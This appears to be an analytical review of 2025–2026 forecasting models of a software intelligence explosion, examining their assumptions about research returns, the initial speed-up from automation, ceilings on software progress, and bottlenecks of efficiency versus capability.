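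*TasteVal* estimates that rate by comparing AI systems with human experts and expressing the systems' taste as a multiplier on computing. In the most recent systems, the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Using this rate in a forecast assumes that taste improves as fast in real frontier research as it does on the test. The measurement replaces a guess about one important input, but the other distributions in these simulations still come from a single forecaster.

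## Simulations of software progress after AI research is fully automated

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates software progress after AI can do all AI research, whereas most of Davidson's 2023 model covers the years before AI can do every cognitive task. The simulations assume that a developer can then replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They also assume that the developer's computing power stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety. In 57% of the Monte Carlo draws, better software alone produces at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace within one year, and in 18% it produces at least ten years' worth.

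### How each doubling changes the next

The simulation starts from Jones's equation, with computing for experiments as a second input to research alongside AI labour. From this, Davidson and Houlden derive a rule for the length of each doubling of software:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. It equals λ times labour's weight in research. They set that weight at one half, so if λ is 0.6, p is 0.3. The r in this rule is p/β, so it already allows for fixed hardware, unlike the r that Erdil and colleagues measured.

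Software cannot improve forever, so each doubling also lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its ceiling. Every run therefore ends in a plateau, not a singularity. The rule also assumes a σ of exactly 1 between AI labour and computing.

| Input | Low | Median | High | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
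| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |
| Parallel-labour exponent (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |

Davidson and Houlden sample r and p independently and calculate β from them. They justify this by arguing that the historical evidence is about the ratio r, not β.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement worth as much as twice the number of AI researchers. In a simulation with all four inputs at their medians, an eightfold speed-up shortens that to about 11 days. Progress then accelerates for four or five months, until software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling and r has fallen to 1. By then the pace is only about a third higher than at the start, and afterwards it slows.

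The first year of this run contains about 35 doublings. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so eight doublings count as one year of AI progress, and 35 count as nearly four and a half. Holding the initial pace all year would give four years of progress. In the median case, nearly all the gain comes from the jump at the start and very little from the feedback loop.

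### Why about 60% of draws accelerate

Davidson and Houlden write that software progress will probably (~60%) accelerate after the initial jump. This figure needs no simulation. Progress accelerates at first if r is above 1, and in a log-uniform distribution the share of draws above 1 depends only on the two ends of the range:

ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = ln 3.6 / ln 9 = 0.58

The 60% therefore follows directly from the range Davidson and Houlden chose, which runs from a third of their median of 1.2 to three times it. The median comes from a series of adjustments to Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision.

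| Step | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 | Data |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 | Partly data |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| No larger hardware on which to find new easy gains | 1.7 | Data, loosely applied |
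| Researchers use up easy improvements before full automation | 1.2 | Judgement |

For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden double r. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The factor of 1.45 for later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, is not based on any measurement.

Davidson and Houlden lower r from 3 to 1.7 by multiplying it by 9/16, the ratio of two estimates of how long training efficiency took to double in image recognition. Epoch AI's estimate is nine months. OpenAI's is 16 months, but it holds the level of capability fixed, which excludes algorithms that only help at larger scales. Both doubling times are measurements, but attributing the whole difference between them to scale is a judgement.

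The last step adjusts r using the assumed distance between software and its limits. If that distance is ten orders of magnitude and r falls steadily to zero over it, each order of magnitude of progress lowers r by 0.17. Davidson and Houlden expect about three orders of magnitude of progress before full automation, which lowers r by 0.5.

The small reduction in r from 4 to 3 may be the most consequential step. Davidson and Houlden give labour half the weight in their equation, so if computing for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, holding it fixed would halve r to 2, and the remaining steps would bring it to about 0.8. They cut r by only a quarter, arguing that the number of experiments at frontier scale has not grown and that work after the main training run needs less computing. Whether the median is above or below 1 therefore depends on a judgement about experiments,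 the same issue that left Whitfill and Wu with contradictory estimates of σ.

The doubling for capability is also open to doubt, because it converts cleverer researchers into an equivalent number of ordinary ones. As a check, Davidson and Houlden repeat the exercise for efficiency alone. They first lower 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency usually brings a smaller gain in the efficiency of running a model. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as using smaller models for easy tasks. This avoids the conversion, but the second adjustment is again a guess.

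### The initial jump

Thirty copies of each researcher, all thinking at 30 times human speed, would supply 900 times as much research labour, but by Davidson and Houlden's equation progress would be only 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5. Extra speed helps more than extra researchers because it doesn't lead to more duplicated work.

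Surveys of AI researchers gave them factors of 10, 21 and 28. They chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. The surveys were very small. The 10 and the 28 match the answers that five current or former employees of AI companies gave in March 2024, when asked about almost the same scenario for an earlier report.

### Results and two variants

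| Years of AI progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 12% |

The 57% in the first row is only coincidentally close to the 58% of draws that accelerate. Three years of AI progress is six years of software progress, so a sixfold initial speed-up is enough if the pace stays constant, and about 60% of draws start at least that fast. Some draws pass the three-year mark with r below 1, while others start too slowly to reach it even though r is above 1.

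Progress cannot cover ten years' worth in one year, however fast it starts, unless the ceiling is at least ten years of progress away. In 40% of draws the ceiling is closer than that, so the outcome is impossible whatever the other inputs are. Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress will not be 30 times as fast over a whole year without a major paradigm shift. However, no draw could have produced 30 years of progress in one year, because the simulations assume a ceiling at most 16 years away.

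Even the lower mark is a large change. Effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase. The simulation leaves out factories, customers and sales, so none of these percentages is a probability of explosive growth. They are conservative in one respect, because the simulation holds computing power fixed, while a real developer would probably keep buying chips.

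The first variant includes the time it takes to train each new system. As progress speeds up, training has to become faster, and developers must use some of their software gains to shorten it. If the pace would have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. The results hardly change, at 57% and 19%, because the adjustment also makes progress slow down more gradually after r falls below 1.

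In the second variant, AI's contribution grows gradually over five years before full automation. Davidson and Houlden then remove the deduction for easy improvements already made, which raises the median r to 1.7, and move the ceiling to between 9 and 19 years away. The share of draws with at least three years of progress in one year is almost unchanged at 59%, but the share with at least ten nearly doubles to 32%. They say their main conclusion still holds, which is fair for the three-year result, but the ten-year result is sensitive to these changes.

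### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling in two parts, both measured by the computing needed to train a system of a given ability. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10^28 operations to train, which is four orders of magnitude more, or two to six allowing for uncertainty.

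The second part is how far learning could improve on the brain. They list seven sources of improvement and guess a range for each:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | at least 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
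| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two parts gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

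One critic objected in an online discussion that the argument doesn't rule out much larger gains. Known physical limits barely constrain learning algorithms, the critic argued, so the upper end of the range for fundamental improvements could as easily be 300 or three million as 30. The critic also worried that a formal model and a Monte Carlo study would make the forecast seem better supported than it is.

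Davidson accepted much of this. He called the estimate for fundamental improvements especially ungrounded, and agreed that the true uncertainty about the ceiling is far wider than the simulated range and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he disputed that the paper contains no evidence on the point. He replied that ten orders of magnitude is more than machine learning has ever gained from efficiency, and that r could fall below 1 long before software reached any ceiling. When he raised the upper limit by six orders of magnitude, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, and the chance of ten years of progress in one rose by about ten percentage points.

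His reply supports the three-year result, which depends mostly on the initial jump, but not the 18%. It adds little support for the claim about 30-fold progress beyond the guesses in the table.

### Forecasting by milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) model the same period differently in *Takeoff Forecast*, which they wrote to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and surpasses people at every cognitive task by the end of that year. They divide AI progress into milestones. For each step from one milestone to the next, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI or extra computing, and how much AI would speed up the work.

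| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Time for humans alone to reach the next milestone (80% interval) | Simulated time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence at all cognitive tasks | 2,000 | – | – |

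They also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which would make the first gap zero. The median for the whole path is about a year, but the 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years.

The 19 years is calculated as follows. Suppose humanity has put in ten years' worth of research when AI matches the median researcher at a leading company, and needs five more for AI to match the best. Total effort has then grown 1.5-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next gap as twice as large, so effort must grow by a further 1.5² = 2.25-fold, from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more years' worth. The ten and the five are both guesses, and small changes to them have large effects on the result. If the first gap takes ten years' worth of research instead of five, the second takes 60 instead of 19.

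The speed-up estimates also rest partly on intuition. For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods, which gave speed-ups of 417x, 26x and 24x. They discarded the first because it "feels too high" and settled on 25x. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that their simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. They describe this comparison as very rough.

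### Research taste as the driver

Eight months after that forecast, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced it with a single simulation of the years before and after full automation. The first of its three stages ends with an "automated coder", AI that can take over all of a company's programming. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with the best human researchers'. The third covers AI's self-improvement from then on.

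Once AI has taken over coding, still more coding labour adds little, but better taste makes each experiment worth more. The forecasters therefore ask whether improvements in taste alone could make progress accelerate, which they call a "taste-only singularity". They draw three inputs for this:

- how much more the best researchers get from each experiment than the median ones
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
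- how quickly new improvements to software become harder to find

The estimate for the second input is based on how fast AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures of skill. This is more systematic than guessing the length of each gap, but it assumes that taste will behave like those other skills.

With Lifland's inputs, 38% of simulations have a taste-only singularity. In the median simulation, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In the earlier forecast, each doubling took about two thirds as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden's rule can be expressed on the same scale, since a doubling of research speed corresponds to 1/p doublings of software, and the length of each then changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1).

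| Simulation | Length of each doubling of research speed, relative to the last | Equivalent r | Share of draws that accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | about 67% | about 2.4 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden, at the start | 89% | 1.2 | 58% |
| AI Futures Model, taste only | 120% | about 0.8 | 38% |

Three forecasts made within nine months in 2025 therefore had medians on both sides of the threshold. Two came from AI Futures Project, with no new measurement of r between them. The group attributes most of the fall between the two to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves.

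Progress can still be fast with a median below the threshold, because computing grows in the newer simulation and coding automation helps somewhat. The simulation gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his personal forecast, mainly because the simulation leaves out AI's work on chips and in the wider economy.

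### Errors and sensitivity in the dates

The same revision delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031 with median inputs. About two of those years came from reducing the effect of partial automation. The old calculation ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before the milestone. Another year came from adding computing for experiments as an input. Corrections to the model's structure therefore moved the date more than any new evidence about AI did.

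The replacement is also sensitive to how it dates the automated coder. It originally did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this choice. A single input controls whether later doublings of the horizon come more easily than earlier ones, and changing it can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The paper suggests using more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up developers' work.

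This is a serious objection to the dates, but it is less directly relevant to whether progress accelerates after full automation. The dates and the acceleration are still linked in the simulation. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doubling times that shorten faster than in the *AI 2027* forecast's median case, compared with 17% of all runs.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopt the suggested measure and give most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Reaching 20 would take just over four doublings, or until about May 2028.

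Extrapolating time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, which weakens the evidence from this agreement. Their August revision also simulates the training run behind each new system. They found that retraining reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff, whereas Davidson and Houlden found that it made little difference.

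### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A larger change followed on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

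In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. The team published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

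Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a slow takeoff, also expects very rapid progress very soon. Many others remain sceptical.

METR's estimate describes a company whose computing power is still growing and whose human researchers still choose much of the work. It is good evidence that full automation could come sooner than these forecasters thought in the summer, but much weaker evidence about r on fixed hardware, because r could be above or below 1 with a twofold acceleration. If AI is already speeding up software research, developers will also have made more of the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for this effect.

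## A simulation with two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden's simulations begin when AI can already do all AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026 by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, examines whether progress could sustain itself earlier, while people still do some of the work. In his model, this requires AI to quickly take over the remaining research tasks and quickly become cheaper to run. Both conditions hold in 49% of the Monte Carlo draws.

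### Why neither kind of progress is enough

Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, the automation share f. Efficiency is the research output that AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Within a task, quality and quantity are interchangeable, so an AI system that writes better code with the same computing power counts as more efficient, not more capable. Capability and efficiency both depend on the level of AI technology, A, which follows Jones's equation. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

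Suppose a developer has 1,000 human researchers, enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more, and AI that can do 90% of research tasks. If the AI becomes more efficient but still can't do the other 10%, the same chips will eventually run millions of AI researchers. But the tasks that only people can do cap research effort at about 370 times the human-only level if σ is 0.61. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows as effort approaches the cap.

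If AI instead learns the remaining tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the 9,000 AI researchers have to cover more and more tasks. Research effort can never exceed that of 10,000 people, even when AI can do almost everything. Progress therefore slows, as it does with a human staff of constant size.

When both improve, the slower one eventually determines the pace. Progress accelerates without end only if

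r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency ratio, r_E, is r applied to the cost of running AI. The capability ratio, r_C, is how many times the cap on research effort doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Passing both tests does not guarantee a dramatic explosion. If the smaller ratio is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate of technology by only about 5%, so the growth rate takes about 14 such doublings to double. Progress can also accelerate for a while even with r_E below 1, if people are the main bottleneck and AI is rapidly taking over their tasks.

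### Calculating the ratios

The technology level A has no natural units, so nobody can measure η, μ and β separately. If research and technology have both grown steadily, however, the ratios depend only on observable growth rates. For efficiency,

r_E = efficiency progress / research growth = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both are continuously compounded yearly rates. A rate of 0.92 means efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, and 0.86 means research staff grow 2.4-fold. The staff figure is the average of two estimates for leading AI companies since late 2022. Dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate is the naive method that gave 2.4 instead of 0.83 for computer chess, where growth had not been steady.

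Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it released only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon of the best systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Larger training runs contributed to this growth but would not be available in an explosion on fixed hardware, so he counts only the 46% that he attributes to software.

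Turning a longer horizon into a larger automation share requires knowing how research time divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes that task lengths above four hours follow a Pareto distribution, under which each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. Its tail index, k, determines that fraction. He estimates k at 1.31 from METR's test tasks, so each doubling automates about 60% of what is left. With σ at 0.61,

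r_C = (k × software share × horizon growth) / ((1−σ) × research growth) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86)

which is 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the cap on research effort about 11-fold.

### Results of 200,000 draws

The table gives each input's distribution and sensitivity index. The sensitivity index is the share of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs that would disappear if we knew that input exactly. A log-normal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

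| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress (a year) | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | log-normal | 0.45 |
| Research growth (a year) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | log-uniform | 0.11 |
| Tail index of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | log-uniform | 0.02 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | uniform | 0.02 |
| Software share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | uniform | 0.01 |
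| Horizon growth (a year) | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | log-normal | 0.00 |

The efficiency ratio exceeds 1 in 56% of draws, the capability ratio does in 85%, and both do in 49%. Only the capability condition holds in 37% of draws, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 95% interval for the capability ratio, 0.60 to 8.22, is even wider than the one for efficiency. The median capability ratio is 2.01, well below 3.45, because the central values of k and σ lie above the middle of their ranges.

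Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows faster than the highest rate of research growth in the study, so the efficiency condition always holds and only failing the capability condition can prevent an explosion.

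The index for σ is low because σ affects only the capability ratio, which is seldom the smaller of the two. The indices cover only the model's inputs, and Tadepalli's model omits the elasticity between research labour and computing for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, that elasticity can rule out an explosion by itself.

Tadepalli warns that the 49% share is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the input distributions to span the published evidence, and he thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model is right. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its ratio is the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

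### How fast is efficiency improving?

The ideal input would be the yearly fall in the computing power needed to run AI on a fixed set of research tasks. Nobody has measured it, so Tadepalli pools four substitutes.

| What the estimate covers | Rate a year | Yearly gain | Weight | r_E from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models | 1.17 | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing to train language models | 0.99 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
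| Computing to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Part of training gains that does not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The highest rate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They tracked the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, between April 2024 and November 2025. They used open-weight models, which any company can run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. They subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware and attribute the rest of the fall in cost to better algorithms.

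This estimate has half the weight in the pool but uses 35 price observations, all for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With all 72 observations of open models, the same method gives a slight rise in hardware-adjusted prices. On a mathematics test, with proprietary models included, it gives an 8.2-fold yearly gain, which would make r_E about 2.4. Selecting the best-value models is reasonable because a company would use such models to run its AI researchers, but the result depends heavily on this selection and on the test.

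Part of the fall in prices may also come from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation from increasingly large models explains most of the threefold yearly gain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If hardware were fixed, developers could not keep training larger models to distill from, so 1.17 may be too high a value to use for a software intelligence explosion.

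Some estimates are far higher. The online post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how much more efficient it becomes each year to match earlier models. A commenter agreed that threefold was too low, but objected that later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and that test questions leak over time.

The rate of 0.99 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their main model assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale, because any departure from this appeared small in their data.

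*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training old and new designs at several small scales and extrapolating the results. It accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. About 350-fold came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and a further 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and training data. Both gains grow with the size of the training run. Only the remaining 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale, which is a growth rate of 0.09 a year over the 11 years.

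Using 0.09 for an explosion on fixed hardware is probably too pessimistic, because the benefit of a transformer depends on how much computing power a developer has, not on whether that amount is growing. A developer with a fixed stock of chips, large enough for a frontier training run in 2023, would still have gained about 350-fold by switching from LSTMs to transformers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that when progress depends on scale, the gain can be much larger on a large fixed budget than on a small one. Counting the whole 3,360-fold gain gives a rate of 0.74, which raises the pooled rate from 0.92 to 1.03 and r_E from 1.07 to 1.19.

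The low figure would be more appropriate if researchers needed ever more computing to find such advances, as the XLab team's findings suggest. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses this problem for automated researchers with small budgets for experiments.

The pooled distribution also doesn't reflect how much the sources disagree, because its width is the average of their separate margins of error, regardless of how far apart their estimates are. Practically no draw therefore comes near a rate of 0.09, although the source of that estimate has a sixth of the weight. If each draw instead used one source picked at random with the same weights, the efficiency condition would hold in about 57% of draws by a rough calculation, almost the same as the original 56%. The choice of sources matters much more. The condition holds in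 about 74% of draws with the price estimate alone, and practically never with the scale-independent estimate alone.

### Time horizons as a measure of automation

The capability ratio, r_C, looks safer than the efficiency ratio, but it depends on a tail index, k, that Tadepalli fitted to only 15 METR tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Starting the fit at two hours lowers k to 0.73 and r_C to about 1.9. Starting at one hour lowers them to 0.52 and about 1.4.

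The longest task in the sample took 18.5 hours. METR's suite includes 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, but only five have measured times, and Tadepalli leaves out the other 26. Omitting them makes long work look rarer than it is, which biases k upwards and exaggerates how much each doubling of the horizon automates. The tasks are also tidier than real research. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they average 3.2 on METR's 16-point "messiness" scale.

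The horizon trend is less of a problem. With METR's slower trend for 2019 to 2025, in which horizons double every 196 days, r_C is still about 2.3. Requiring an 80% success rate on tasks, instead of METR's 50%, also makes no difference, because horizons have grown equally fast at both rates.

Company data provide a rough independent check. Chan and colleagues report that, by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The remaining share therefore fell from 99% to 74%, a rate of about 0.7 a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a rate of 2.5 a year before the adjustment for software's share. Using 0.7 in his formula lowers r_C to about 0.96, just below the threshold.

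Anthropic's figure depends on how staff use AI as well as on what AI can do, and it covers only five months, during which automation may have been speeding up. The true ratio could therefore be well above 0.96. But the check casts doubt on the claim that capability is comfortably fast enough, and therefore on the claim that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

### Experiments, dates and full automation

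Leaving out computing for experiments could change the result most. Tadepalli calls his paper a theory of how AI labour can contribute to an explosion, not a full account of computing. He allows for experiments only at the top of the range for research growth, 1.15, which includes them as a research input.

Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed hardware has a much larger effect, because it would also divide both ratios by three. With research growth at 1.15, the central efficiency ratio becomes 0.27 and the central capability ratio 0.86. Fewer than 1% of draws would then pass both tests. But better software might ease or remove the hardware bottleneck. The simulation does not address whether it would, so the share of draws that pass both tests could be anywhere from almost zero to about half.

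The growth rates also come from different periods. Most of the evidence on training efficiency covers 2012 to 2023, but the figure for research growth covers the hiring boom since late 2022. If research staff grew more slowly in the earlier period, dividing by the later rate makes r_E too low. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, which would raise r_E above 4. The period of the price data is closer to that of the staff data, although the price gains of 2024 and 2025 may be due in large part to earlier research.

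Drawing the inputs independently matters less. The two ratios are already linked because research growth appears in both, but a draw with slow efficiency progress can still assign software a large share of horizon growth. If these inputs were linked, more draws would meet both conditions or neither. But as long as 56% of draws meet the efficiency condition and 85% meet the capability condition, the share meeting both must be between 41% and 56%, however the inputs are linked.

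The model always leaves some tasks for people, though their share shrinks towards zero. This assumption lowers the result only slightly. If AI could do every task, the capability condition would disappear and the share of draws with an explosion would rise from 49% to 56%. A more serious limitation is that the model treats AI with better research judgement than any person only as an efficiency gain, so it leaves out the "taste-only singularity" that the AI Futures Project simulates.

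### Following one improvement around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues need fewer assumptions about tasks. They ask how much a small gain in AI capability raises the capability of the next generation of systems, and multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs
- the percentage rise in research effort from a one-point gain in AI capability
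- the number of points that capability gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a given proportion

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They set the return to research at 1, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate that it rises 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. To reach the threshold, each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 does.

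The actual figure seems to have been lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

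Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it appeared to be strengthening. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, which supports their conclusion. But 9% is an average, and the latest gains have probably been worth more than the early ones. The threshold also depends on the return to research, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models lowers it to 8%, below the observed 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms as a whole improve tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. Uncertainty about efficiency progress is therefore as much of a problem here as in Tadepalli's simulation.

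In an appendix, they separate the efficiency of running AI from the efficiency of training it. AI researchers that need less compute to run form a second feedback loop. Its strength adds to that of the main loop, so the two together can cause an acceleration that neither would cause alone. This is compatible with Tadepalli's rule that the smaller ratio determines the outcome, because his rule describes the limit as technology advances indefinitely. At any earlier point in his model, efficiency and capability both contribute to the growth of research effort, and one can partly make up for the other.

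Evidence on the second loop is discouraging so far. METR researchers gave AI agents growing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than people's did. If this is typical, running more copies of today's systems adds little once they have found the easy improvements. The result also weakens Tadepalli's assumption that quantity can replace quality within a task.

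Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found almost no data on spending to run AI researchers, the only kind of computing in Tadepalli's model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is no longer small, research inputs are growing much faster than either calibration assumes, and the returns to research are lower unless algorithmic progress has sped up by as much.

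## Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, models both the growth of computing power and the economy that pays for it. Tadepalli's model and Davidson and Houlden's simulations keep computing power fixed and leave out that economy. In GATE, spending on AI leads to automation, automation raises world output, and higher output pays for more AI. With the default inputs, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that they consider this extremely unlikely. They designed GATE to show how the parts of the process fit together, and they put much less trust in its numbers.

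### From spending to automated tasks

The first part of GATE models how spending becomes effective compute. Money can buy chips or fund research on better chips or software. Better software gets more out of every chip in use, while a better chip design improves only the chips that people buy afterwards. Both kinds of research follow Jones's equation, with spending in place of researchers, and both slow down as they approach a ceiling. The default ceilings allow chips to improve 100,000-fold from their 2025 level and software 10,000-fold.

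Effective compute can then train AI systems or run them. As in Davidson's 2023 model, larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks. *GATE* starts with 10% of the world's tasks automated. That share begins to rise at about 4×10^30 FLOP of training compute and reaches 100% at about 3×10^36, with each tenfold increase automating roughly another 15% of tasks. Using more compute to run the AI on each task can also make up for a smaller training run. This cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 300, lowering the two thresholds to about 10^28 and 10^34 FLOP.

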